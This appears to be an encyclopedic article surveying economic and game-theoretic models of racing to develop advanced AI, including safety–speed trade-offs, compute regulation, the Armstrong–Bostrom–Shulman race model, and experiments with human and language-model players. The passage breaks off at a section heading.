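# Economic models of delay, regulation and compute policy for advanced AI

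## The coordination problem and the tools proposed for it

Economists and formal political scientists treat the development of advanced artificial intelligence as a coordination problem, in which each participant acts sensibly but the combined result is one they all dislike. The participants are the companies that train the most capable AI systems and the states that compete through them. Whoever develops advanced AI first gains profit or power, but haste raises the chance of a disaster, such as a loss of human control over the systems, that would harm winners and losers alike. Researchers use models of this problem to study how fast competitors will go, how fast they ought to go, and which policies would narrow the gap. The question became practical in September 2026, when the heads of several American AI companies spoke in favour of slowing down, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating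 Against Catastrophe*.

### A race between two developers

In a simple example, two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100. Each can work slowly, which leaves time for safety, or fast. If both work at the same speed, each expects half the prize. If only one works fast, it expects 90 and the other expects 10. A disaster would cost each developer 100, whoever wins the prize. Its probability is 10 percent if both go slowly, 25 percent if one goes fast and 40 percent if both do. These figures are arbitrary and only illustrate the mechanism. Each cell below gives A's expected payoff first and B's second.

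| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 40, 40 | −15, 65 |
| A goes fast | 65, −15 | 10, 10 |

The 40 in the top-left cell is half the prize minus a tenth of the disaster loss, and the other entries follow in the same way. If B goes slowly, A earns 65 by going fast and 40 by going slowly. If B goes fast, A earns 10 by going fast and loses 15 by going slowly. Going fast is therefore better for A whatever B does, and by symmetry the same is true for B. Both go fast and earn 10 each, although each would have earned 40 if both had gone slowly. The bottom-right cell is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Economists call this contest a race, in which the first or best developer gains a prize and each can move faster by taking less care.

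By speeding up, A gains another 40 of the prize but adds 15 percentage points of disaster risk, which costs A 15. This also takes 40 from B and costs B 15 through the added risk, but A ignores both losses. They are externalities, which are costs or benefits that a decision-maker ignores because they fall on others. The 40 is a transfer from B to A, while the added risk is a loss to both. Economists compare such choices with those of a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who counts everyone's costs and benefits. The planner would ignore the transfer and compare the totals, which are 80 if both go slowly, 50 if one goes fast, and 20 if both do.

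The industry-wide speed limit modelled in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) maximises the companies' joint payoff. It leaves out customers, who gain when better AI arrives sooner, and people who own no part of any developer but would be hurt by a disaster. Gan notes that the limit can therefore miss the social optimum, even if all the companies would choose it together.

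In the table, a large enough disaster would deter the developers from going fast. If the loss is L instead of 100, going fast still gains 40 but adds an expected loss of 0.15 × L, so the race stops once L passes about 267. That result depends on each developer's speed adding to the danger. If a single fast developer is enough to push the risk to 40 percent, then against a fast rival A faces the same 40 percent whatever it does. The expected loss is then the same for both of A's choices, so going fast is better by 40 however large L is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar cancellation for a race to deploy first.

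In the altered game, with L at 200, a developer that faces a slow rival earns 30 by staying slow and only 10 by racing, because racing would now create the danger. It is then a Nash equilibrium for both developers to stay slow, and another for both to race. Which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

Hockey players once faced a choice similar to the one in the first table. According to the Taipei Times (2005), players skated without helmets when the choice was theirs, but in secret ballots they almost always favoured a rule requiring helmets. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling, quotes a magazine report that many players expected a helmet to put them at a disadvantage. A rule removes that disadvantage because it makes every player wear one.

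The counterpart in AI is a common rule that limits every competitor, rather than one developer's own restraint. Gan compares the two in a simulated industry of three companies. When one company alone cuts its research to the level that would best serve all three, its rivals cut theirs only part of the way to that level. The probability of disaster then falls 27 percent as much as it would if the same limit bound all three. That percentage depends on assumed inputs, but the reason for the shortfall is general. The restrained company falls behind, and its rivals still have a prize to win.

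### Hazard, and the two ways it accrues

The table treats disaster as a single draw, but most of the models spread the risk over time using a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 over a year. The probability of getting through the year without disaster is e^(−0.12), about 0.89, so the probability of disaster is about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because disaster can happen in a later month only if it has not happened in an earlier one.

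Whether slowing down helps depends on whether the danger is a state risk or a step risk. State risk accrues with time spent at a given level of capability or technology. The usual example is an asteroid strike, which becomes more likely the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect asteroids. Step risk accrues with each advance to a higher level, as when a developer trains a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

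Suppose a developer crosses some stretch of capability in ten months. State hazard is 0.005 a month, or 0.05 over the crossing, and the steps contribute another 0.05, for a total of 0.10. At half speed the crossing takes twenty months. State hazard then contributes 0.10 and the steps still contribute 0.05, so the slower pace by itself raises the total hazard to 0.15.

The argument for delay therefore rests on what people do with the extra months. If safety research in that time halves both kinds of hazard along the way, the total falls to 0.075, below where it started. In this example research has to remove more than a third of the hazard before going slowly pays. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes the same trade-off as a formula:

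hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, which continues to protect later, stronger models. Pacing, or developing more slowly than is possible so that safety work can catch up, adds months of state hazard but gives S time to grow. A complete pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues because existing models remain in use.

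If safety does not improve with time alone, the case for moving quickly can be strong. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) studies a world in which hazard depends only on the level of technology. Moving faster through the dangerous levels then lowers total risk, provided that safer levels lie beyond them, while stopping permanently at any level with a positive hazard makes catastrophe certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find no such general answer for step risk, which comes from individual experiments. If each risky experiment carries a fixed danger however many run at once, running them sooner doesn't change the total risk. A later version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds the case in which hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, so that faster growth raises step risk.

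### Compute as an input

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems, or the amount of calculation they perform. A developer uses compute to serve customers, to do capability research and to do safety research. Serving customers means running finished models that answer questions or write code, which engineers call inference. Capability research means training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods. Safety research includes making models pursue the goals their developers intend, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them. All three uses draw on the same chips. In the scenario behind both of Gan's papers, a company at full speed gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers.

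Compute is a scarce input with competing uses, and a government can put a price on it or limit it. Care is much harder to regulate directly because an outsider cannot easily tell a thorough safety test from a perfunctory one. Gan draws on earlier work to argue that regulators can detect compute, monitor it and separate training from inference. Separating the two matters because a limit on training alone could leave existing services untouched.

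Cutting research compute slows research by a smaller proportion than the cut, so a limit on research has to be large to cause much delay. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, and that a company's total compute doubles every six months. Under those assumptions, a company that reduces research's share of its compute from 50 to 25 percent takes 22.1 months to make the progress it would otherwise make in 18.

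### The families of tools

Delay is the simplest of the proposed tools. A society can postpone adopting a technology while it learns about the harms, or developers can slow the work that creates it. Either way, society gives up benefits now in exchange for protection later.

Taxes and rules on conduct let the developer decide but change what its decision costs. They include fines, liability for harm, subsidies for safety work and mandatory tests. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that an activity does to others. In the first table, a Pigouvian tax on going fast would be 15, to cover the extra disaster risk that a fast developer imposes on its rival, but the developer would still gain 10 by going fast and paying it. Only a charge above 25 stops the race, because the tax also has to offset the incentive to win the prize.

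Compute policies act one stage earlier, on an input to AI development. Governments can make compute more expensive or cheaper, cap it, restrict its export, or attach legal duties to training runs above a compute threshold. Regulators have long had to choose between fixing a price and letting the quantity vary, or fixing the quantity and letting the price vary. For AI, they might also fix a ceiling on risk or a deadline on delay.

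Agreements between states apply a common rule to developers in different countries, which no single government can do. But the states then face the same coordination problem as the developers. If every state complies, none gains on the others, but a state that secretly speeds up improves its chance of winning the prize. The agreement therefore depends on whether the other states can notice and respond in time.

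### Where the models come from

The models of a race descend from earlier work on patents. In Loury (1979), *Market Structure and Innovation*, several identical firms invest in research and the first to finish takes the whole prize. A firm's investment determines its rate of success, and a firm with a rate of 0.1 a year expects to finish in ten years. If two such firms compete, each has an even chance of winning, and the expected wait for the first success falls to five years. As rivals enter, each firm invests less, but the first success still comes sooner. Each firm also invests more than would be best for the firms together, because it ignores that its effort lowers the others' chances of winning.

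*Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) likewise found that a market can produce "excessively fast research". Neither model implies that rivals always race to the end. A later paper, *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed that the player who is behind should drop out if the leader can be sure of staying ahead. How hard the two compete depends on whether the one behind can overtake the leader, and on what each knows about the other's progress.

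Excess speed in a patent race wastes money or duplicates effort. In the AI models, research can also cause a disaster that ends the game for everybody, and Fudenberg and Koh cite this as the difference between their model and the older races. The mathematics of such a disaster comes largely from environmental economics, which from the 1970s onwards studied catastrophes whose probability depends on a stock that a planner controls, such as accumulated pollution. In Gan's model, safety knowledge is a second stock. It lowers the hazard, and developers build it with the same compute that advances capability.

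Schelling's work on arms control examined how mutual fear can lead to conflict. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two duellists. Econlib's *Thomas Schelling* recounts his observation that if each were sure of surviving long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by firing first or have much reason to fear that the other might. Restraint between enemies can therefore be stable when a surprise move brings no advantage. In an AI race, the corresponding question is how large a lead a developer could build before its rivals noticed and responded.

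### What a formal model can and cannot show

Gan proves in a formal model that a company in a race requires a larger cut in hazard to accept another month of delay than the industry as a whole would. Each company counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates, and it also risks losing the prize. The proof does not require an estimate of how dangerous AI is. Concluding that the race is therefore faster than the industry as a whole would choose requires the further assumption that a month's delay reduces hazard more when companies are moving faster.

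Other results are calibrations, in which an economist puts numbers into the equations to see how large an effect might be. In Gan's main case, three racing companies cross the critical stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of disaster. Under a common rule they take 69 months, and the probability is 6 percent. The 75 percent is an input, a judgment taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies devote half their compute to capability research, and he set the strength of competition for the prize to produce that share. Unsurprisingly, competition for the prize then explains most of the race in his results. If the probability of disaster under racing is set at 25 percent instead of 75, competition for the prize accounts for an average of 44 percent of the gap in disaster probability between racing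 and the common rule, down from 65 percent.

The advice also reverses if safety research provides no protection. In that case, a month of delay in Gan's calibration adds danger at every speed, and there would be no reason for a common rule to slow anyone down. Gan notes that nobody has measured, in units of hazard, how much protection a month of safety research provides. The 6 percent under his common rule depends on an estimate of this protection that he fitted indirectly. The forecasters judged that a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it would cut the probability of disaster to about 40 percent, and Gan assumed that a year's pause would do the same.

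## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model of a race

The two developers in the earlier table were equally capable and could only go slowly or fast. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) study a race among any number of teams that differ in ability and each choose how much safety to give up for speed. The paper was a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI & Society* published it online in 2015 and in print in 2016. Its most surprising result is that teams can take less care when they know more about one another's abilities.

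### How the race works

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which represents its talent, money and other resources. Each capability is a separate random draw between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

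The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The parameter e measures enmity between the teams, from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Safety precautions disadvantage a team only by making it less likely to win the race. A team would therefore choose complete safety if it had no rivals or did not mind who won, so all the danger in the model comes from competition.

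Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium in three cases. With public information, every team knows every team's capability. With private information, each team knows only its own. With no information, teams do not know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues considered this last case close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

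### Two teams with public information

Suppose one team leads the other by a capability gap Δ, and the leader chooses safety s. The laggard can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning is then worth slightly less than s − Δ to the laggard, because its safety level is also the probability that its AI succeeds. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The laggard therefore declines to undercut the leader when

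s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = Δ / e, or complete safety if Δ / e is more than 1.

For example, let the capabilities be 0.7 and 0.4, with e at 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent probability of disaster. The laggard could win only with a safety level below 0.3, which would earn it slightly less than 0.3. It earns 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by losing, so it does not undercut the leader. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.5 and earn almost 0.5, more than the 0.4 it would earn by losing.

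The laggard's equilibrium safety level is 0.3, so the leader cannot take more care and still win. When e is 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3 and the probability of disaster rises to 70 percent.

These figures are for a single pair of capabilities. If both capabilities are random draws between 0 and 1, small gaps are more likely than large ones, and the average gap is one third. At e = 1 the leader's safety equals the gap, so the average probability of disaster is two thirds. At e = 0.5 the leader's safety is twice the gap, until it reaches complete safety at a gap of 0.5. A gap that large occurs in a quarter of draws. The probability density of the gap is 2(1 − Δ), so the average probability of disaster is

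∫ (1 − 2Δ) × 2(1 − Δ) dΔ, from Δ = 0 to Δ = 0.5, which equals 5/12, or about 0.42.

Armstrong and colleagues give a general formula that produces the same two figures. For n teams, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) when µ is below e. When µ is above e, the formula adds the term (µ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)µ^n).

### Teams that know less

With no information, every team is in the same position and chooses the same safety level. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But the cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so in equilibrium

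s = µ / (en), or complete safety if that is more than 1.

With private information, a more capable team takes more care, because it has a better chance of winning without cutting corners. A team with capability c chooses

s = c / (1 + e(n − 1)), again with a maximum of 1.

With two teams and full enmity, each team's safety level is half its capability. The table below shows the average probability of disaster that the formulas give when µ is 1. The percentages illustrate the model and do not estimate real danger.

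| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

### Why information raises the risk

In all three cases the most capable team wins. Cutting corners doesn't change which team that is and only makes its AI more dangerous, but a team that stopped while its rivals continued could lose.

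Teams cut safety less when they do not know where they stand. Such a team cannot tell whether a small cut would change the result. Most of the time it would not, but the cut adds danger whenever the team wins. A laggard that can see it is only slightly behind knows that a small cut would put it ahead, and the leader, knowing this too, lowers its own safety to prevent it. Close races therefore become very dangerous, while lopsided ones become safe. With two teams at e = 0.5, the safety of lopsided races cannot make up for the danger of close ones, because teams that did not know their positions would have chosen complete safety in every race.

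Private information can be safer or less safe than public information. With two teams and e = 0.5, a team with capability 0.9 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.6. If it could also see its rival's capability, it would choose complete safety against a rival at 0.1 and a safety level of 0.2 against a rival at 0.8. On average, public information is safer in this case.

The order reverses when µ is large, and public information becomes more dangerous than private information. With private information, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. With public information, the top team takes risks if the second team is close behind, which is more likely than every team being weak. With two teams, full enmity and µ at 4, the probability of disaster is 8 percent with private information and 23 percent with public information.

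The no-information case is always the safest of the three, but which of the other two is safer depends on µ and e. The abstract's statement that danger increases the more teams know is therefore too simple. In later models of races between states, public information also reduces risk under some conditions.

### Capability, enmity and the number of teams

When µ is large, differences in ability matter much more than the speed a team gains by skipping precautions, so risk is lower in all three cases. With two teams, full enmity and public information, raising µ from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of disaster from 67 to 42 percent. When µ is close to 0, almost any team can win by taking less care than the others, and in equilibrium none takes any precautions. Lower enmity also reduces risk in all three cases, because a team that minds losing less will risk less to avoid it.

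Adding teams increases the danger both when teams have no information and when information is public. A team with no information is less likely to win against more rivals, so it loses less by making its AI unsafe. When information is public, adding teams tends to bring the top two closer together in capability.

With private information, extra teams raise the risk when µ is low but can reduce it when µ is high, because a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. The effect of an extra team can also differ in dynamic models, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, in which developers respond to one another over time.

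### Fewer teams and less enmity

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that groups should merge where they can. To reduce enmity, they suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies and agreeing on common aims. They see little prospect of changing µ, which depends mostly on the technology, although funders could favour approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. They write that sharing information can help when both µ and enmity are low. If either is higher, secrecy can help in their view, but it also makes trust harder to build.

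Merging teams can increase the risk of disaster, depending on which teams merge. The comparison between two teams and five assumes a fresh random draw of capability for every team, whereas a real merger joins particular teams. Suppose three teams with capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 race with public information and full enmity. The leader's safety equals its gap over the second team, which is 0.4. If the two laggards merge and reach a capability of 0.7, the gap shrinks to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises from 60 to 80 percent. A merger between the leader and the second team would instead widen the gap to at least 0.5. Sharing technology can also increase the risk if it brings a laggard closer to the leader without reducing enmity enough to compensate.

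Enmity depends partly on how much more the winner gets than the losers, and a contract could change that. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add to the model a promise by every developer to donate a share τ of any extremely large profits to good causes. Losing then costs a developer less, because part of the winner's profit goes to causes that the loser also values to some degree. The teams behave as if enmity were

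e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd),

where d measures how bad a developer considers the donation, from 0 (as good as winning the profits itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). With two teams, public information, µ at 1 and full enmity, a pledge of half the profits with d at 0.4 lowers effective enmity to 0.625. The probability of disaster falls from 67 to 49 percent.

Pledging everything would bring effective enmity to zero and make both teams completely safe. Each would then expect a payoff of 0.6, compared with 0.17 without the pledge, so both would want to sign before they knew who was ahead. Bova and colleagues propose that the contract take effect only if every competitor joins. They acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise.

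### The assumptions

The abstract of the journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), makes the policy advice conditional on the results persisting "in more realistic models and analysis". Several of the model's simplifications could affect the results.

Each team chooses its safety level only once, so teams cannot promise restraint for as long as their rivals show it, or punish a rival that breaks that agreement. Armstrong and colleagues describe how rivals might reach the equilibrium through a series of small cuts in safety, but do not model that process.

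In the model, each team's capability is fixed, so a team that is behind can catch up only by taking less care. Actual developers can also raise money, hire researchers or copy methods. The model also assumes that every precaution slows development, although some safety work may make a product more useful, and customers may avoid a company with a record of accidents.

The model has no government. In comments on *AI arms race*, an online post about the paper, one reader suggested adding a regulator. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman do not analyse one, but a simple case follows from their set-up. Suppose a rule sets a minimum safety level of 0.5 for both teams, with public information and full enmity. A leader with a gap of 0.3 can then choose 0.8, which is more than the rule requires, because the laggard would have to go below 0.5 to beat it. Without the rule, the leader would choose 0.3. Averaged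 over all gaps, with µ at 1, the rule lowers the probability of disaster from 67 to 21 percent. This result depends on the regulator being able to measure safety. Evolutionary models, in which successful strategies spread by imitation, examine fines and rewards instead.

The model assumes that only the winner can cause harm. In the earlier example at e = 0.5, the laggard chose a safety level of 0.3, which had no consequences because its AI never appeared. If the laggard released its system anyway, and the two risks were independent, the probability of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.6 × 0.3, or 82 percent instead of 40 percent. Teams that expected this would probably choose different safety levels, so the figure only illustrates how much risk the assumption can leave out.

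The model also leaves out time. It treats delay as losing a place in the race, so it cannot show how long developers should wait or whether waiting would itself add danger.

### An experiment with people

People may not behave as the equilibrium predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a related game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, with pairs of participants playing rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round.

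The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner, or both players after a tie, then risked losing everything they had earned in the game. The probability of this loss was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Unlike the disaster in the Armstrong model, the loss affected only the player who had taken the risk.

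Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Before collecting the data, they predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that a player's general attitude to risk, which they measured with a choice between gambles, would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe in 56 percent of decisions in both the 60 and 90 percent groups, and in 64 percent of decisions in a 10 percent group that the researchers added later.

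The meaning of these rates depends on the maximum risk. Two players who always choose Safe expect 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe expect 68 points each before accounting for the risk of a setback. That risk reduces their expected points to about 61 each at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. In the 10 percent group, Unsafe was therefore slightly better for the pair, so choosing it was not a failure to cooperate. In the 90 percent group, Unsafe was far worse, but people still chose it more than half the time. The researchers' evolutionary model predicts almost no unsafe play at that level when selection for successful strategies is strong. The model fits the human data better when they add a lot of random behaviour.

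After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han explored what else might explain the choices. The clearest association was with the opponent's last move. After a player had chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. When the researchers allowed each pair to have its own tendency towards unsafe play, this ratio fell to about 1.3 and was just short of statistical significance at the 5 percent level.

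The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. That estimate is significant at the 5 percent level only when the analysis accounts for the player's first move. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated relationship is reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis that combines these situations finds no clear effect of position.

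### The same game with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included both researchers, later repeated the game with seven language models, several of them small, inexpensive versions, and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rate of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. Claude Opus 5 responded to the risk much more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe in nearly all rounds when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

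People also varied more. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. Human players showed all eleven, while nearly all of the two Claude models' games fell into two. A model with an average close to the human one could still play quite differently from people. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54 percent of the time, but the opponent's last move, the best predictor of human choices, did little to predict the model's next move.

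In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20 percent of decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead and in 33 percent when it was last. When the instructions described the company's executive as inclined to take risks, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63 percent) than in last place (50 percent). Pham and colleagues suggest that this reversal occurs because Unsafe moves are faster, so players that choose them often are more likely to be in the lead. The same problem affects the human data, because nobody assigned players to be ahead or behind.

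Adding players did not steadily increase unsafe play. GPT-5-nano's rate was 16 percent with three players, 27 with four and 22 with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 83 and 87 percent. These results do not test the Armstrong model's prediction about extra teams, because the payoffs in each round changed along with the number of players.

A language model can also make valid moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of questions that required it to update the state of the race and 17 percent of questions about expected payoffs. The check does not show how well the seven models understood the game.

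### From players to firms

A laboratory game lets researchers change one condition at a time, which is impossible with actual AI companies. Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the maximum risk. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play came from competition. The unsafe choice also paid more in every round, which would have tempted some players even without a race. A comparison group without a rival, or without a prize for finishing ahead, would help separate these motives.

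Generalizing from players to firms is an even larger step. The participants were individuals who made quick choices for a few pounds, with no colleagues, regulators or customers to answer to, and they could not talk to their opponents. The options were labelled Safe and Unsafe, so players knew which was dangerous, while a developer often has to decide without knowing how much danger a shortcut adds. The rate of unsafe choices in such a game is therefore not evidence of how often companies cut corners. The players' responses to each other are more useful. They suggest that a developer may shorten its safety tests after a rival has done so, a hypothesis that could be checked against company records.

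A closer test of the Armstrong model would give players different capabilities and let them choose how much safety to trade for a better chance of winning. A disaster would wipe out everyone's earnings, and the experimenter would randomly decide whether players could see each other's capabilities. This would show whether people take greater risks when they know a race is close, which neither 2026 study examined.

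## Races between states and what rivals know about each other

In the Armstrong model, teams choose their precautions once, and none can wait for a safer design. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when states would deploy a dangerous technology before learning to make it safe. They focus mainly on military and political uses of AI. Their examples of a disaster include an AI adviser that wrongly concludes a rival is about to attack and recommends striking first, and a cyberweapon that criminals steal.

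### Deploying now or waiting

Two states compete for a decisive strategic advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's level as well as its own. In every period, each state either waits or deploys a version of the technology no more advanced than its knowledge allows, without knowing what the other will do. At the end of the period, each state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without danger.

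Below level 3, a more advanced version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. If a state deploys the newest version it can build, the probability of disaster is δ₀. If it deploys the version one level below that, the probability is δ₁, which is smaller because the state has had longer to understand that version. An attempt can also fail harmlessly, in which case the race goes on.

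The winner receives 0, the loser −e, and both receive −1 after a disaster. As in the Armstrong model, e measures enmity, and states are highly adversarial when e is close to 1. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would take few risks to beat the United States to a new weapon, while Russia might take many.

### Which laggards gamble

Suppose the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and each has only a 1 percent chance per period of moving up. An attempt with a level 1 version has a 13 percent chance of ending the race, in disaster or victory. The laggard, which has only just learned to build that version, has an 11 percent chance of disaster and a 2 percent chance of victory. If the leader uses the same version, it has a 1 percent chance of disaster and a 12 percent chance of victory.

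A laggard that expects to lose gains e if it wins instead, and loses a further 1 − e if it causes a disaster. With e at 0.5, the gamble gains 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 and costs 0.11 × 0.5 = 0.055, so the laggard waits. With e at 0.9, it gains 0.018 and costs 0.011. The laggard now gambles, although disaster is more than five times as likely as victory. In general it gambles when

e × (chance that the attempt ends the race) > δ₀.

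A laggard therefore waits if it is only moderately hostile, or if its technology is too weak to give it much chance of winning.

If the laggard catches up, both states are at level 2, and each has an even chance of winning if both wait for mastery. Either would still rather deploy the level 1 version at once if e × 0.13 is more than 2δ₁, which here means an e above about 0.15, but both now understand that version well. With these numbers, the model gives the following probabilities that the race ends in disaster.

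| Enmity (e) | One state ahead | States tied at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.17 | 4% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 7% |

At 0.17, both states wait while one is ahead and start deploying once they are tied, so catching up increases the danger. At 0.9, catching up removes most of the danger, because the laggard no longer risks deploying a technology it barely understands. Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern for certain ranges of the risks and of the speed of learning, and find it numerically in a wider range.

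The table shows the lowest-risk equilibrium in each case, which is the one they study. Suppose a level 2 version, when it is a state's newest, has an 11 percent chance of disaster and a 14 percent chance of victory. At e = 0.9, a tied race then has another equilibrium, in which both states deploy that version because each expects the other to. The probability of disaster in that equilibrium is about 43 percent, so the laggard's catching up makes almost no difference to the risk. The finding that a close race can be safer therefore depends on the two states settling on the more cautious equilibrium.

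### When safer technology increases the danger

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. In the model, a state may deploy its newest version once it becomes somewhat safer, when it would otherwise have waited or deployed an older one.

Stafford and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the states' enmity is only 0.3 and the older version always has a 5 percent risk of disaster. If the newest version has a 22 percent risk, both states wait while one is ahead. They deploy only if the laggard catches up, and then they choose the older version. The overall probability of disaster is about 4 percent. If researchers reduce the newest version's risk to 16 percent, the leader deploys it immediately, the laggard does the same, and the overall probability rises to about 17 percent. Even if researchers cut the newest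 version's risk to 5 percent, the overall probability would be about 5 percent, slightly higher than when that version's risk was 22 percent.

Once states are deploying their newest versions anyway, further safety improvements reduce the danger. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner, so safety research is less likely to backfire between them than between states that were being careful. Lower enmity itself never increases the probability of disaster in the model's lowest-risk outcome.

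Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes delay sharing a partial safety advance until it is large enough to outweigh the extra deployment it encourages, or might focus on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an online tool based on related work, likewise warns that technical safety research may not be enough alone. Delaying a safety advance is risky in practice, because it helps only if the advance would change a state's decision. A researcher who misjudged this would withhold protection from states that were going to deploy regardless.

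### When a lead does not guarantee victory

The states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can see each other's progress, but military programmes are usually secret. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, return to the Armstrong model to study what happens when states know more or less about each other. They keep its payoffs, its randomly drawn capabilities and its three information cases. But the state with the better performance, meaning capability minus safety, no longer wins for certain. Its chance of winning is

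1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in performance)).

The parameter m is decisiveness, or how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, each state wins half the time, whatever the lead. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62 percent of the time if m is 5 and 99 percent of the time if m is 50. The Armstrong model is the case in which m is infinite.

Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which approach will work and luck matters, and high when the route is clear and the state with more resources can expect to get there first. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the same work, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) argue that decisiveness would be high for AI if developers could reach their goal by training models with known methods and ever more compute.

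In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was feasible, and spending rose sharply.

Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous because cutting corners on safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. If the winner is decided almost at random, a state has little reason to give up safety.

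### A wide gap and a narrow gap

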